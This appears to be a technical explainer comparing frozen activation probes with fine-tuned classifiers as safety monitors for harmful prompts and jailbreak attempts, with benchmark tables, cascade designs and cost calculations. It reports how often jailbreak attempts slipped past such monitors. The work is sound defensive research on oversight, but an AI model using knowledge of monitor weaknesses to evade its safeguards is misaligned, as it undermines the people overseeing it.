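A frozen probe can serve as a diagnostic baseline or as a detector, but the two uses call for different designs. A baseline should be simple and built the same way for every model, so that a difference in score reflects a difference between representations. A detector only has to make few errors on the inputs it receives, so its developer can combine layers, try several pooling rules and add hidden units, even if much of the accuracy then comes from the probe rather than the representations.

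Let $A$ be the anchor's score, $D$ the score of the best frozen probe a developer can build, and $F$ the score of a fine-tuned model on the same test. The fine-tuning gain over the anchor has two parts:

$$F-A=(D-A)+(F-D)$$

The first part comes from using the frozen activations better, and the second from changing the model. If the scores are 80, 86 and 88, the fine-tuned model scores 8 points higher than the anchor, but a company that replaces its best probe with the fine-tuned model gains only 2 points. One model's gain over $A$ can't be compared with another's gain over $D$.

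Using the anchor as a detector loses 6 points in this example, and the loss can be larger on long inputs, where averaging over all the tokens dilutes a short harmful passage.

### What a more flexible probe adds

Extra capacity often adds very little on a standard benchmark. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe to recognise harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, a dataset with many deliberately misleading examples. Each probe read the average activation $z$ of a prompt's tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, averaged over five seeds.

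| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Bilinear | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| Multilayer | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Polynomial | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The bilinear probe here weights products of pairs of numbers from the activation. The polynomial probe, which the researchers designed, adds higher powers to a linear score:

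$$s=w_0+w\cdot z+\sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64}\lambda_{k,r}\,(u_{k,r}\cdot z)^k$$

The vectors $u_{k,r}$ and the numbers $\lambda_{k,r}$ are learned. On Gemma this takes about 1.38 million weights, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

The largest improvement over a linear probe is 1.5 points, and on Qwen3 the bilinear probe does worse. Part of the improvement also depends on the layer. The table's Llama results come from a choice between layers 16 and 20, but in a wider search, the linear and polynomial probes both did best on validation data at layer 12. At that layer, the linear probe scored 84.62 on the test set and the polynomial probe scored 84.78, so using a better layer removed most of the polynomial probe's advantage.

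A researcher who wants a baseline therefore loses little by staying with a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks raised doubt about how much a flexible probe has learned by itself, and a linear probe avoids that doubt.

For a detector, the benchmark probably understates the value of capacity. Oldfield and colleagues also tested their Gemma probes on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, about 7% of them toxic. The linear probe flagged 12.5% of the non-toxic prompts, and its precision was only 33%. The polynomial probe flagged 8.0% of the non-toxic prompts with a precision of 44%, and it caught slightly more of the toxic ones. The researchers attribute the low precision of both probes mainly to ToxicChat's different definition of harm, a problem that could be fixed by training on examples labelled under the right definition but not by adding capacity.

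The polynomial probe can also serve as both a diagnostic baseline and a detector. The researchers fit the linear part first, freeze it, and then add one power at a time. A developer can report the linear part's performance as the baseline and use the whole polynomial for detection. The higher powers need to run only when an input's linear score is close to the threshold.

### Comparisons on the same training data

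A test of whether a fine-tuned classifier beats a probe should train both on the same examples. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published two comparisons that come close to this.

In the earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They compared probes on a large Claude 3 model with separate classifiers fine-tuned from smaller Claude 3 models. They measured performance by the area under the curve, with false-positive rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. This scale gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas ordinary AUROC gives the lower range almost none.

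| Detector | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Comparable separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to one costing 25% |

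Anthropic keeps the main model's architecture confidential, so the compute figures in the first, second and fourth rows are only illustrative. The probes in the first two rows were trained in the same way and differ only in the pooling rule applied at inference. That rule determines whether the probe performs worse than the smallest classifier or better than a much larger one.

The last row describes a *partially fine-tuned* classifier. The developer copies the model's final layer and trains the copy to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. The main model keeps its original layer, so its answers don't change, and the classifier reuses what the lower layers have already computed. With one retrained layer, the classifier performed almost as well as a version of the whole model fine-tuned for the task. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

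Retraining one layer therefore gave most of the improvement that fine-tuning made over the linear probe. The question added after the prompt, which asks whether the prompt is harmful, doesn't seem to explain the retrained layer's success, because the probe in the third row also used such a question and did no better than the moving-average probe.

The later comparison used a stronger probe. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, joined into one vector. Its purpose was to stop conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the model was still writing. The training labels applied to whole conversations, although a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. The researchers dealt with this by averaging the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weighting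 the loss towards the highest averages. With $s_t$ for the score at token $t$,

$$\bar s_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}s_{t-k},\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar s_t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\bar s_j)}$$

and the total loss is the sum of each position's logistic loss times $w_t$. A harmless opening gets almost no weight, so the probe can score it as harmless without penalty. One confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a great deal.

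The test set contained about 7,000 conversations in which people tried to get around Claude's safeguards. The researchers set every threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did better than a classifier fine-tuned from a small internal model and almost as well as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times the size of the internal model. About 1.4% of the attempts got past the probe, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Two detectors with the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic can therefore have very different rates for a particular group of users.

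Probes that used all the layers performed better than probes that used fewer. But a probe that uses all the layers would not work as a diagnostic baseline, because it does not show which layers contain the information.

To illustrate the cost, *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes Google's Gemma 3 27B as an example. An all-layer probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activations. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers, that is

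$$2\times46\times4{,}096=376{,}832$$

or about 377,000 operations per token. Those dimensions don't match the model. Oldfield and colleagues give its width as 5,376, and its published configuration has 62 layers, which would make the figure about 667,000. The argument survives the correction. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, still some 12,000 times as many. Both figures for the probe assume that the main model is processing the text anyway.

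A third comparison is more favourable to fine-tuning and prompting. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect conversations where the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They trained attention probes on Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned smaller models on the same synthetic examples, then tested both on six other datasets. They also prompted models to do the task without training them for it.

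The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They beat the fine-tuned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but not the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the largest prompted models did best. The larger fine-tuned model did worse than the smaller one, which suggests that its training settings were poor, as the researchers acknowledge. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor 55%.

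A few labelled examples from the setting where a detector will be used can change this ranking. With 32 examples from each test dataset's development split, the probes improved markedly, and with more they overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned classifiers the same examples, so the classifiers might have improved as much or more.

### When the training data differ

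Several apparent advantages of one method over the other mainly reflect better training data. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested probes on OpenAI's GPT-4o for harassment, violence, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. They report that a much smaller fine-tuned moderation model matches or slightly exceeds their best methods on harassment and violence. They call this evidence anecdotal, and the moderation model was trained on a different, larger dataset. The comparison shows that a small fine-tuned model can be enough when a task has plenty of training data, but it doesn't show how the methods would rank with equal data.

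The comparison in *Beyond Linear Probes* is instead biased in favor of the probe. On WildGuardMix, a linear probe on Gemma scored an F1 of 86.9, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, but only the probe had been trained on WildGuardMix. The probes' performance suffered on ToxicChat, which defines harm differently from their training data.

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, also compare probes with ready-made safety classifiers, but their main contribution is a way to use context with less computation. Many recent models contain a small extra layer that speeds up generation by drafting the next few tokens for the full model to check. The researchers keep this layer frozen and append one to five learned vectors to the text. Because the layer has already processed the text and stored its intermediate results, it only needs to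 run on the new vectors. A linear classifier reads the final output. The detector has at most about 20,000 trained weights.

On a test of whether a user's request contradicts the system's instructions, the method reached 90.7% to 92.0% accuracy with Qwen3.5-27B. A small neural network on the last token's final-layer activation reached 81.7%, and the MultiMax probe reached 93.5%. The gaps were smaller on multilingual safety prompts, where the method reached 76.2% to 78.2%, the small network 75.0%, and the MultiMax probe 77.8%. That test had only 500 prompts, so differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

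The order changed when probes trained on the safety prompts with Qwen3.5-9B were tested on unfamiliar data from WildGuardMix. The speculative probe scored 79.0%, about the same as on the safety prompts, while MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. This is a single transfer test, and the speculative probe did worse than the simple neural network in some tests on MiniCPM, a model whose drafting layer had much less training. A developer with a well-trained drafting layer has good reason to try the speculative probe, though each task still needs thousands of labelled examples.

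### Rare harms and false alarms

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose 100 messages in a million are harmful. A detector that catches 80% of them at a 1% false-positive rate raises 80 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the false alarms fall to about 1,000 and the share of alarms that are correct rises to 7.4%. These figures assume the detector still catches 80% of the harmful messages, but a stricter threshold normally misses more of them. For half of the alarms to be correct at 80% detection, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.008%, or one false alarm per 12,500 harmless messages, which few detectors reach by themselves.

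This is why developers often use a probe to screen every message and a classifier, which takes more compute, to check only the messages the probe flags. In the table, the classifier is assumed to confirm as harmful 90% of the harmful messages it receives and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Detector | Harmful messages flagged | Harmless messages flagged | Correct alarms | Messages the classifier reads |
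|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, 80% detection, 1% false positives | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Probe, 80% detection, 0.1% false positives | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% | 0 |
| Probe, 50% detection, 0.1% false positives | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% | 0 |
| First probe, then classifier | 72 | 100 | 42% | 10,079 |
| Probe with 95% detection and 5% false positives, then classifier | 86 | 500 | 15% | 50,090 |

The first combination removes 99% of the false alarms and sends the classifier only 1% of the messages, but it can't catch the 20 harmful messages that the probe missed. A looser threshold for the probe recovers most of them but requires five times as much classifier computation. False alarms at this first stage waste computation but don't bother users.

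The table assumes that the classifier flags only 1% of the harmless messages that reach it. This is optimistic, because the probe has already misclassified those messages and the classifier may too. If the classifier flagged 10% of them, the first combination would raise 1,000 false alarms, and only 6.7% of its alarms would be correct. A second stage is therefore most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first.

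*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some evidence that probes and fine-tuned classifiers complement each other. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two fine-tuned classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's also stopped more jailbreak attempts than using either alone.

Anthropic's final system uses both ideas. A linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 monitors every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5. The final score for those conversations combines the two:

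$$s=0.55\,s_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,s_{\text{classifier}}$$

The researchers ran this system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 per million. If only 100 in a million were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct.

The new system uses 3.5% of the computation of Anthropic's previous safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the previous safeguard added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and the new one adds about 1%.

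The evidence that the system with a probe also blocks more attacks is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for an older two-stage system without a probe. At the older system's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the result is compatible with no improvement.

The rule for choosing which messages to pass on has to suit real traffic. McKenzie and colleagues sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. In their tests, this often matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell near the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. When one message in 10,000 is harmful, the messages near the median are ordinary harmless ones, so the rule would send the classifier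 the wrong messages. A fixed threshold on the probe's score, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem.

### What should decide the choice

A probe needs the model's activations, which a company usually can't get if it uses the model only through a text interface. It could run the same text through an open model and probe that, but paying for that full run would remove the probe's main advantage. A small fine-tuned classifier may be cheaper than running a large model only to read its activations.

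Fine-tuned classifiers can mistake harmless prompts for unsafe ones. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 400 million parameters to recognise unsafe prompts. On test prompts from the same source as the training data, these models had a balanced accuracy of 78.0% to 84.6%, compared with 76.8% to 78.9% for a prompted model twenty times larger. But they flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 2% to 3% for the larger model. The researchers did not test frozen probes, which might have the same weakness.

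**Labels.** Without labelled examples, prompting a language model is the natural starting point, but it can fail where a probe would succeed. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compares the two on code from the probes' training distribution. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about the code's security with 49% to 52% accuracy, while probes on the same models reached 72% to 77%.

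A handful of positive examples can be enough to train a probe. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers using one to ten positives. Using hundreds or thousands of negatives, rather than equal numbers of negatives and positives, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. Adding synthetic positives from a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but making ten or twenty times as many hurt performance. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, so rarer kinds of misbehaviour may need more examples.

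If computation is available but labels are scarce, Tillman and Mossing recommend appending a question about the category to the text and probing the last token, which was generally their most data-efficient method. The case for fine-tuning is stronger with tens of thousands of labels, and retraining one layer is a sensible first test of whether fine-tuning helps.

**Latency.** A probe can score each token as the model writes it, which lets the system stop a harmful answer partway through. A separate classifier can check a prompt while the main model is reading it, but it checks the output at least one step late. Adding a question to the text also takes extra time, as does using a retrained layer that depends on such a question. In a two-stage system, only the small share of messages that reach the second stage is delayed.

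A probe and a retrained layer both read the main model's activations, so any update to that model can make their weights or thresholds unsuitable. A separate classifier gives the same text the same score whichever model wrote it, although a new model may write different kinds of text. A separate classifier is therefore the better choice when the main model is updated often, unless the developer keeps a labelled dataset and refits the probe after each update. Refitting a probe takes little computation, so a probe is easier to use when the definition of harm changes more often than the model does.

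**The measured gain.** Fine-tuning is worth its cost if the errors it avoids cost more than the extra computation and maintenance. Let $\pi$ be the share of messages that are harmful, and let the probe have true- and false-positive rates $T_P$ and $R_P$ and the fine-tuned classifier $T_F$ and $R_F$. With $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$ for the costs of a missed harm and a false alarm, and $K$ for the extra cost per message, the condition is

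$$\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}(T_F-T_P)+(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}(R_P-R_F)>K$$

At the detection rates of 43% and 55% from the high-stakes study, with equal false-positive rates and 100 harmful messages in a million, the better monitor catches 12 more harmful messages per million. Running it on every message is worthwhile only if one extra catch is worth more than about 83,000 runs of the monitor. If one message in ten were harmful, one extra catch would take only about 83 runs.

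The rates in this calculation should come from the best frozen probe, not the anchor, and from data that resembles the detector's traffic. The probe and the classifier also need equal tuning. When Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at preset learning rates, full fine-tuning led by 2.1 points on one architecture. When they searched over the same learning rates for both, full fine-tuning trailed by 0.4 points. A fine-tuned classifier's two-point lead over a hastily fitted probe could also disappear with equal tuning.
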